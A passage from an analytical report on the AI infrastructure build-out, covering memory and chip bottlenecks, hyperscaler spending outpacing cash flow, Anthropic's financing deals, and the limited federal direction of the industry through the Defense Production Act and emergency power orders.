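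Logic and memory factories take years to build and equip. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona factory and is installing the machines, but production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, according to the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. An EUV machine typically arrives more than a year after it is ordered, so a chipmaker must order its machines well before the building is ready. A new $13 billion SK Hynix memory plant will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

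Server factories are much quicker to build, but making the servers has become harder. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had manufacturing problems with its Blackwell racks, which hold 72 processors each, and that its denser Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly been delayed until 2028. Epoch AI's component data don't cover parts beyond the processor, so they don't show how scarce rack and network parts are.

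### What four designers used in 2025

Epoch AI compared what the four American designers used with the world's supply to find out which component was holding back production in 2025. It estimated how many chips each company had made from sales and inventories, then used the chips' specifications to calculate the logic, memory and packaging they needed. It also allowed for the delay between production and shipping, because factories make the logic about 16 weeks before a processor ships and package it about eight weeks before shipping.

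The four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory had been the main bottlenecks.

The larger a customer's share of a product, the less it can gain by outbidding others. The four designers used 12% of logic wafers, so they could in principle have used about eight times as many by taking them from makers of phones and PCs. They already had 90% of the HBM and could have gained only another ninth this way. Any further growth had to come from new capacity or from chips that needed less memory. A large share does not by itself prove a shortage, since one customer can take nearly all of a product that nobody else wants.

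The bottleneck has also moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC expanded packaging, the four designers' share of it fell to 80–85%, but they took nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027.

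Logic chips could be the next limit. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total supply stayed the same, its share would rise from 12% to 96% in three years. Supply is growing, but newer AI chips also need TSMC's most advanced processes, where there are fewer wafers to divert from other uses. TSMC's management says demand for AI chips still far exceeds what it can supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

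TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, compared with the four or five that used to be normal, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) puts TSMC's 2026 capital expenditure at $60–64 billion.

In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. That is more computing power than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Using a model of memory supply, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will make the equivalent of close to 100 million H100s in 2028. Nvidia's output would therefore grow about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for all AI computing sold since 2024. Other designers' output could grow faster, because Epoch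 AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls from 52% to 44%.

On these figures, memory slows the build-out but does not stop it. The training cluster Aschenbrenner projects for 2028, with 10 million H100-equivalents, would take about a tenth of Nvidia's output that year.

### The price of memory

Memory rose from 52% of the cost of components in AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion over the two years. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about $20 billion of the increase, partly because newer chips have more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the older H200 has 141.

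Akimitsu uses a simple rule to show which expensive inputs matter:

percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of the cost × percentage rise in the input's price

China produces about 99% of the world's gallium. A chip contains so little of it that even a large price rise hardly affects the chip's cost. The danger is losing the supply altogether, and in 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States.

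Macquarie, an investment bank, expects prices for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). If memory makes up 63% of a processor's component costs, doubling its price would raise those costs by 63%. The price of the finished processor would probably rise by a smaller percentage, because it also includes the designer's profit. Nvidia has responded partly by reducing the memory specifications of its next flagship chip, according to Epoch AI's Huawei report.

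SK Hynix's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much suppliers have gained. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the previous quarter and that its average price rose by nearly 30%. Operating profit was $62 billion, or 80% of revenue. A year earlier, Jacobs's *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* (2025) reported that the company had sold out for 2026. SK Hynix now says it has effectively sold out through 2029.

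SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, though it has an interest in customers believing that. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas expects supply of DRAM and flash storage to roughly match demand by mid-2027. Micron, however, expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. These forecasts cover ordinary memory as well as HBM, so cheaper PC memory would not necessarily mean that AI companies could get all the HBM they wanted.

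### Conversion without an order

Memory comes closer than any other part of the build-out to passing the conversion test, which is whether existing factories stop making civilian goods. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips, so a manufacturer can move wafers from PC memory to AI memory, although it also needs equipment to stack the chips. That is a much smaller change than switching a factory from cars to bombers.

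Manufacturers have given priority to HBM and server memory, and DRAM for PCs has stayed scarce, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. PC and phone makers are likely to put less storage in their devices to offset component costs. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that expensive components were hurting consumer markets.

Late in 2025, some large cloud companies accepted DRAM contract prices up to 50% higher than in the previous quarter, and even then could expect at most 70% of what they had ordered, according to CNews' *Крупные производители микросхем заставляют облачных и GPU-гигантов перейти на долгосрочные контракты* (2026). Memory makers moved their output towards the customers who would pay most, without any government ordering them to. In 1942, by contrast, the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, and no buyer could have kept a factory open by offering more.

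Prices can also move capacity back to PC memory, which becomes more profitable to make as it becomes scarce. MS Hwang of Counterpoint Research told CNBC, according to UDN, that soaring prices for ordinary DRAM and flash storage explained most of SK Hynix's jump in profit, even though HBM prices were rising too. AI companies therefore have to keep outbidding other buyers for capacity.

Two of the other bidders for memory, Ford and General Motors, have signed long-term supply deals with Micron, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*.

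TSMC shows less sign of conversion. High-performance computing, a broad category that includes AI processors, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). But smartphone revenue rose 10% from the previous quarter. Higher prices may account for part of that, but AI has not pushed phone chips out of TSMC's factories. TSMC is also adapting equipment from an older process to a newer one, UDN reports, but both processes can make chips for phones as well as for AI.

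The memory industry therefore only partly meets the test. Consumers are paying more for less memory, but factories still make memory for PCs and phones.

### Factories that outlast their orders

A memory company must commit billions of dollars to a factory that may open four years later and then needs many good years to earn back its cost. Until recently, its customers renewed their contracts quarterly or yearly. If they stopped buying when the factory opened, the company would have high fixed costs and falling prices, as has happened repeatedly in the memory industry. Turbine makers hesitate to expand for the same reason.

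SK Hynix's spending suggests that caution limits its expansion more than lack of money does. It will spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, up from about $23 billion in 2025, according to Inc. Russia. It also plans about $75 billion in dividends and share buybacks for the year. Part of that $75 billion comes from a one-off gain on selling shares in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, and factories take time to build. But the three HBM makers also have little reason to end such a profitable shortage quickly.

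New competitors add to the risk. Memory companies' shares fell sharply in October after CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, said it was introducing a new memory design, according to UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026). The shares recovered after SK Hynix reported its results, but a factory that opens in 2030 could still face much more Chinese competition than factories do today.

Suppliers have responded with longer contracts. SK Hynix has signed contracts of up to five years with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung plans to put 60–70% of its memory capacity under such contracts. Some of its contracts set a minimum price, and customers pay deposits. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and the EUV machines in them.

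A deposit makes it expensive for a customer to abandon a supply contract. Suppose a customer agrees to buy memory for $100 and pays $30 in advance. If the market price falls to $80, paying the remaining $70 is still cheaper than giving up the deposit and buying elsewhere. The customer gains by leaving only if the price falls below $70. Goldman Sachs estimates that, with 30% paid in advance, DRAM prices would have to be 32–51% below its forecasts before Samsung's customers gained by leaving, and 38–54% below before SK Hynix's customers did.

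Deposits protect sales volumes better than prices. SK Hynix told investors that its contract prices move with the market, so its revenue could still fall sharply even if every customer stayed. A five-year contract is also short compared with the life of a factory. If a customer signs in 2026 and the new plant opens in 2030, the contract covers only about one year of the plant's output. Samsung's contracts partly solve this, because the two sides can add another year at each annual review.

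Long contracts help finance new factories, as the Defense Plant Corporation did in the 1940s, but AI companies and their suppliers share the risk that the government carried then. These contracts favour customers with enough cash to pay years in advance, so a small electronics company may struggle to get memory even if it offers the current price.

### China's smaller supply

American export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, HBM and the machines that make them. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, relies increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and achieves about half the transistor density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI puts the arithmetic speed of Huawei's best chip at about half that of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

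Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before new controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Only 240,000 of those chips would use HBM made in China, and half of the total would use a slower type of memory.

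CXMT is expanding quickly, but even Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation puts Huawei's 2030 output at 12–18 million H100-equivalents, only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows the effect at a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, most of which it added between March and August 2026. Epoch AI put the site's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, but the share falls to about 5.5% using Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2.

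Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still fewer than Colossus 1 had in March 2025. One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but the gap is consistent with the estimates of Huawei's production.

Imports could change this much faster than new Chinese factories. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures also make this plausible, since an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and three million of them would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

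## How large the spending is and who carries the risk

Companies can get around many shortages of power and memory by paying more, so the pace of the build-out also depends on how much they can earn and borrow. By late 2026, the largest companies were spending more on the build-out than their businesses brought in.

### Towards a trillion dollars a year

The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure rose from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion, which is more than the four companies below plan to spend between them, probably because it includes others such as Oracle. The four companies' plans are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The cash figures show what was left after capital expenditure and are from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900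 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Cash left over, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
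| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26.1 billion |

Microsoft's October plan was $5 billion lower than its July one, but only because suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

The companies have mostly just hinted at what they will spend in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Vanguard puts analysts' consensus for the largest cloud companies at about $1.1 trillion, and Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

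SpaceX has the boldest plan, which Finance.ua reports is to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026. The company raised $86 billion by selling shares to the public in June, so it would need several times that amount from lenders, customers or new investors.

Analysts have recently underestimated spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). They now expect spending to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year until 2030, whereas Aschenbrenner expected worldwide AI investment to reach $8 trillion by then.

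### Why estimates of the share of GDP differ

Epoch AI puts investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest technology companies' spending at about 2% of GDP for the year. The figures can both be right because the first covers a type of investment and the second covers a group of companies.

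The companies' figure covers everything they build worldwide, including ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Epoch AI's figure covers investment by every company, but only in the United States, and includes computers that have nothing to do with AI. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's estimate, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI, out of 1.5% for all computing infrastructure.

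The company figures give nearly the same result. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of $530 billion. About 70% of such spending is in the United States, according to Epoch AI, and about 75% is for AI, according to a December forecast in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025).

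| Spending in the first quarter of 2026, at a yearly rate | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Four companies, worldwide | 1.7% |
| The part in the United States | 1.2% |
| The part of that for AI | 0.9% |
| Epoch AI's estimate of AI-related investment by all companies | 0.8% |

The match is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders. But it shows the two published figures are consistent. Spending also rose quickly during the year, and the four companies' latest plans come to about 2.3% of GDP for 2026 as a whole.

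These shares do not measure how much AI adds to GDP, because many of the chips are imported. National accounts count a server as investment wherever it was made, and then subtract imports. If a company pays $100 for a server with $70 of imported parts, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $30.

Multi-year totals cause more confusion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments. That is more than 3% of one year's GDP, but the payments stretch past 2031.

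At 1.4–2.3% of GDP, the build-out is larger than the Manhattan Project (0.4%), Apollo (0.8%) and the telecoms boom (roughly 1%) were at their peaks, though the part attributable to AI alone, 0.8%, only equals Apollo. It is much smaller than the British railway boom (roughly 7%) and a small fraction of the 42% that the United States spent on the Second World War. Even $1.1 trillion in 2027 would be only a little over 3% of GDP. By scale, AI is one of the larger investment booms but far from a war economy.

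The telecoms comparison depends on what counts as part of that boom. Nangle, in the Financial Times, puts AI investment at about 1% of GDP and says this is roughly half the dot-com boom's share. His dot-com figure presumably includes computers and software as well as cables.

### When spending overtook cash flow

Until recently these companies paid for data centres mainly from operating cash flow, the money a business brings in before any investment. In June, Epoch AI reported that operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 23% a year since the spring of 2023, while their capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

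In that quarter, the four companies in the first table spent $26 billion more than they took in. That excludes Oracle, which had already been spending more than it took in. Over the first nine months, the five companies together spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion, according to Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*. It was the first such shortfall in records going back to 2011.

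Alphabet and Meta ran short sooner than Epoch AI's trends had suggested (early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta). Alphabet would have been about $4 billion short even without a $5.2 billion European Union fine. A single quarter can mislead, though, since Amazon, for example, takes in a lot of its cash at the end of the year. Over the previous 12 months the four companies still had $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects the shortfall at the largest companies to last through 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

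A company can run short of cash while making a profit, because it pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from its profits over several years. All five companies were still profitable when Epoch AI made its forecast.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

Shareholders were the first to receive less, as the five companies cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. The companies also sold $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion. Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (2026) reports that even Microsoft, which still covers its spending, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017.

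Meta is selling about $35 billion of ordinary and preferred shares and may sell another $60 billion later. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have offered to buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Some of that money could come back to them as chip orders. This kind of circular finance worries investors because it can make demand look stronger than it is, but $5 billion is small next to Meta's spending of at least $135 billion this year.

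Capital expenditure can understate how much a company is committing to AI, because leases let it use equipment that someone else has paid for. Meta is putting up 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

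Purchase commitments are larger still: Alphabet has promised suppliers $924 billion, and Meta has about $825 billion of spending commitments. Like the long-term contracts for memory chips, these commitments help suppliers finance new capacity. Adding up commitments across the industry would count some money twice, because the money Anthropic has promised Google for computing helps Google meet its own commitments to chipmakers.

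### How Anthropic borrowed against future revenue

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan, most of it borrowed by others.

About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. Apollo and other investors lend the money to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the loans from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers most of any remaining shortfall.

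Senior lenders supply $30 billion, are repaid first and have Broadcom's guarantee. Junior lenders supply $4.5 billion without a guarantee and earn 8.5% interest, while most of the senior lenders earn 5.75%. Epoch AI treats this 2.75-percentage-point difference as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth, because some of it reflects the value of being repaid first.

Here is how the losses would be divided if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion still owed. The sale prices are hypothetical, and the calculations exclude interest and assume that Broadcom sells the equipment instead of taking over the lease.

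| Equipment sells for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion, its reported limit | $1 billion |

The actual sums would be smaller because investors release the money in about 16 stages and Anthropic repays some of it along the way.

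A further $15.2 billion is paying for data centres at five sites. The developers rent the space to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which rents it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier computing. Its evidence is good for deals of this size, but only 13% of the money for the chips was lent without a guarantee. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way by 2028. At the same ratio, that could require guarantees of nearly $600 billion, so either more companies would have to offer them or lenders would have to accept more risk. Epoch AI published the study in August, before a sharp fall in technology shares.

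Anthropic's results have so far rewarded the lenders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Computing cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, over $25 billion a year by February, is less certain because OpenAI has not filed public accounts. Anthropic's value is also less certain. Unnamed investors cited by Reuters put it at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before.

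Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel, equal to about 11 years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. A New York Times tally, cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), goes up to $807 billion over a decade, including agreements that depend on conditions such as delivery. Anthropic can only afford this if it keeps growing quickly. It also gets about a quarter of its revenue from five customers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

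### Who loses if revenue falls short

Shareholders would lose first. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networks, which it writes off over six years, and the rest on data centres, which last longer. If the four largest spenders all split and wrote off their spending the same way, and the data centres lasted 20 years on average, spending in 2026 alone would cut their combined profits by about $90 billion a year, whether or not customers came. In late October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value in a month, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Those losses could reverse if AI revenue arrives.

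How much lenders would lose depends on whom they lent to. Alphabet's operations brought in $127 billion in nine months, slightly more than its long-term debt, so its bondholders are fairly safe. Lenders to a single data centre project can recover their money only from the rent, the equipment and any guarantee. Many of these lenders are insurers and private credit funds, which invest other people's savings, so some losses could reach policyholders and pensioners.

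Guarantees protect lenders by moving the risk to companies that already depend on AI. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and guarantees the rent on its data centres. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose on all three at once, probably when its other AI customers were also cutting back.

Utilities and their customers face a smaller but longer risk. Anthropic has leased its chips for five years, and Fluidstack has leased one of the data centres for ten, but a gas plant or transmission line can run for decades. If a data centre closes early, somebody still has to pay for the equipment that served it. AEP Ohio now requires binding contracts and collateral, which put more of that cost on the developer. Without them, the cost falls on households and factories that did not choose to take the risk.

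Taxpayers have already contributed, mainly through tax breaks. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the immediate federal deduction for equipment is worth $61 million to a 100 MW site. With state incentives, the total is about 4% of the site's lifetime value. Governments would also collect less tax if profits collapsed.

The build-out still falls well short of the state finance test. In Anthropic's deals, private lenders supply the money, and Broadcom and Google carry much of the risk that the state carried when it owned wartime factories.

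## How far governments direct the build-out, and what full direction would add

Private money pays for most of the build-out, but a government can direct an industry without paying for it. It does so when officials decide what gets made and who gets scarce inputs, as American officials did in 1942. A government can also use weaker measures, by paying for what it wants, permitting what it used to delay, or asking companies for promises. Since 2025 the US federal government has used all of these methods for AI and its power supply. Most of its orders have gone to power companies and grid operators, while technology companies still decide which data centres to build.

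### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main American law for directing industry. Title I lets the president make companies fill some orders before others. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, the government could use this power to make manufacturers serve federal or domestic customers before foreign ones. If a data centre's order for gas turbines got a priority rating, the manufacturer GE Vernova would have to fill it ahead of earlier orders. But the rating would not increase that year's turbine output, so another customer, quite possibly another data centre, would wait longer.

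Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, cost-sharing, purchases and promises to purchase, according to Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026). Promises to purchase are the most relevant for makers of turbines and transformers, who hesitate to expand because orders could stop. The government could agree to buy the equipment if nobody else wanted it, and so take on the risk that Curtiss-Wright refused in 1940.

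The Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements to solve supply problems together. President Trump used this provision for munitions in June 2026, after the war with Iran had run down American missile stocks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. He asked companies to cooperate rather than ordering them to convert factories, even for weapons in wartime.

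For energy, Trump went further on paper. On March 13, 2026 he gave the energy secretary direct authority over the priority of energy contracts under Title I. On April 20 he signed five determinations, the formal findings that Title III requires before the government can spend. They cover:

- coal supply and coal-fired power stations
- petroleum production and refining
- natural gas pipelines, storage and export plants
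- grid equipment
- large-scale energy infrastructure in general

The grid determination, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), lists transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the special steel used in transformers. Trump found that American industry could not supply them in time without federal help. In all five determinations, he also waived the usual conditions for Title III, such as notifying Congress and analysing the cost of each award.

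None of the five determinations covers AI chips or data centres, though the White House gave AI's demand for electricity as one reason for supporting coal. Mondaq's *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion* takes the view that the determinations do not waive permits or environmental reviews. A company could therefore receive federal money for a power line and still be unable to build it.

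### Where the money went

A determination lets the Energy Department spend money but doesn't provide any. Shortly after Trump signed the five determinations, the Federation of American Scientists found only three possible sources of funding. Congress had set aside $1 billion for the Act in 2025, although some of that might already have gone to a deal with MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. The Pentagon had asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, but $30 billion of that depended on a budget bill that Congress had not passed. The Energy Department also had $375 million for grid equipment, which it could use alongside the Act but probably not under it.

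The department has mostly drawn on the $1 billion. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists most of the awards up to late October, and BIC Magazine's *DOE deploys defense funds to resuscitate U.S. refineries* gives the figure for refineries.

| Purpose | Announced funding |
|---|---|
| 13 coal-fired power stations | Up to $425 million |
| Oil refineries | Up to $150 million |
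| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Total | Up to $742 million |

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of about $730 billion in 2026, which is $742 million roughly every nine hours.

The coal plants could help to supply data centres, but the refineries and export terminal will not. Only the transmission award, whose full name includes the words "Large Load Growth", clearly concerns the queue for grid connections. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026), utilities would fit better wires to existing lines and use sensors to measure how much power the lines can safely carry at each moment. This would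 add about 290 MW of capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades, though the whole project will take 48 months. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone needs more than four times that much power. Some of the money replaces earlier support. Boudreau (2026), in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, reports that the department turned to the Act as a Biden-era infrastructure grant ran out.

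None of the announced awards pays for a new turbine or transformer factory. The separate $375 million programme comes closer to doing so, but its first $237 million is still open, with full applications due by February 8, 2027, according to Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Energy funds $237 million to strengthen domestic electric grid* (2026).

Officials don't seem to have chosen the projects by looking for the tightest bottleneck. Roll Call reports that they announced several of them beside Republican candidates in competitive races. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries by stretching the meaning of national defence. He writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most such subsidies, but the list of awards supports his argument.

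Akin Gump expects the Energy Department to use its existing loan programmes too, which are far larger than $1 billion. But a manufacturer deciding on a factory that will run for decades also has to consider how long federal support will last. Akin Gump warned in May that the Act's core powers would expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed them, and that a later president could cancel the determinations. The department was still announcing awards in October, and the $1 billion remains available until September 2027, but that is little help to a company whose new factory would open in 2030.

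### Land, laboratories and a pledge

Much of the federal effort gives developers permission to build. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres, including those that add more than 100 MW of demand, and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department has offered land at Oak Ridge and elsewhere as part of the same effort. Developers decide whether to apply, what to build and which customers to serve. The government still has some influence as a landlord, because it can choose between applicants and put conditions in a lease.

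With the Genesis Mission, the government comes closer to directing the build-out, but it mainly directs its own laboratories. The Energy Department cannot use the mission to tell Microsoft or Google which models to train.

In March 2026 the White House asked large technology companies to commit to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which they agreed to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for the infrastructure that serves them. War on the Rocks explains that no single regulator could enforce the whole pledge, so a company could pay the full cost of its wholesale power and still leave other customers paying for part of the local lines.

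The Energy Department also tried to settle who controls connections to the grid. In October 2025 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules that would speed up large connections, which states have usually overseen. In June 2026 FERC ordered each regional grid operator under its authority to justify its rules for large customers or propose new ones. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes the order as part of a longer effort that began with PJM. These orders are binding, but they cover grid operators' rules and do not set which data centre gets power first.

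### Emergency orders

The strongest commands come from Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935, which lets the energy secretary direct power stations and grid operators during an emergency. From 2000 to June 2025 the government used it for 20 events, more than half of them caused by weather. Between May 2025 and April 2026 it issued 43 orders and extensions, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026). Many forced companies to keep old power stations, including at least 4.4 GW of coal capacity, available after their planned closing dates. The first of these orders were unusual because the grid operators had not asked for them.

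The other new use is for backup generators, the diesel units that data centres, factories and shops keep for power cuts. The Energy Department estimates that more than 35 GW of this capacity sits unused across the country. During a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Texas grid operator to make large users run their generators if it had exhausted its own resources. Fox 4's *Texas winter storm* (2026) reports that hospitals, emergency services, water treatment works and several other kinds of site were exempt, but data centres were not.

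Wright issued similar orders for the central United States in July and for the PJM region from October 13 to 16. The July order only let the operator call on backup power if needed, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026). The October order let PJM use backup generators as a last resort before declaring the most serious level of emergency.

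Under Wright's orders, data centres may have to leave the grid so that households can stay on it. This is the opposite of a wartime priority rating, under which the most important factories keep their power when others lose it.

In August Trump also declared an emergency over some foreign-made grid equipment and moved to keep it off the American grid. Manufacturers wanted clearer rules, especially for digital products whose country of origin is hard to determine (Walton 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). In his April determination, Trump had cited shortages as well as reliance on imports. Restricting imports may make the grid more secure, but it could also lengthen the wait for equipment in the short run.

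| Federal measure | Type | Effect on the build-out |
|---|---|---|
| Title I of the Defense Production Act | Could command | No announced priority for data centres, their turbines or AI chips |
| Title III awards | Pays | Up to $742 million, mostly for coal and oil |
| Federal land and faster reviews | Permits | Developers choose whether and what to build |
| Genesis Mission | Commands laboratories, asks companies | Combines federal computers and data for research |
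| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Asks | Companies promise to pay for their own power |
| Orders against plant closures | Commands | Power companies keep old plants available |
| Backup generator orders | Commands, in emergencies | Large users may have to leave the grid |
| Limits on foreign grid equipment | Commands | Utilities have fewer suppliers |

The federal government therefore directs parts of the electricity system, mostly to prevent blackouts and keep coal plants open. It does not decide how many AI chips the country makes or, apart from export controls, who gets them. On the test of state direction, the build-out is closer to the British railways, which needed Parliament's approval for each line, than to the war economy.

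### What a war economy would override

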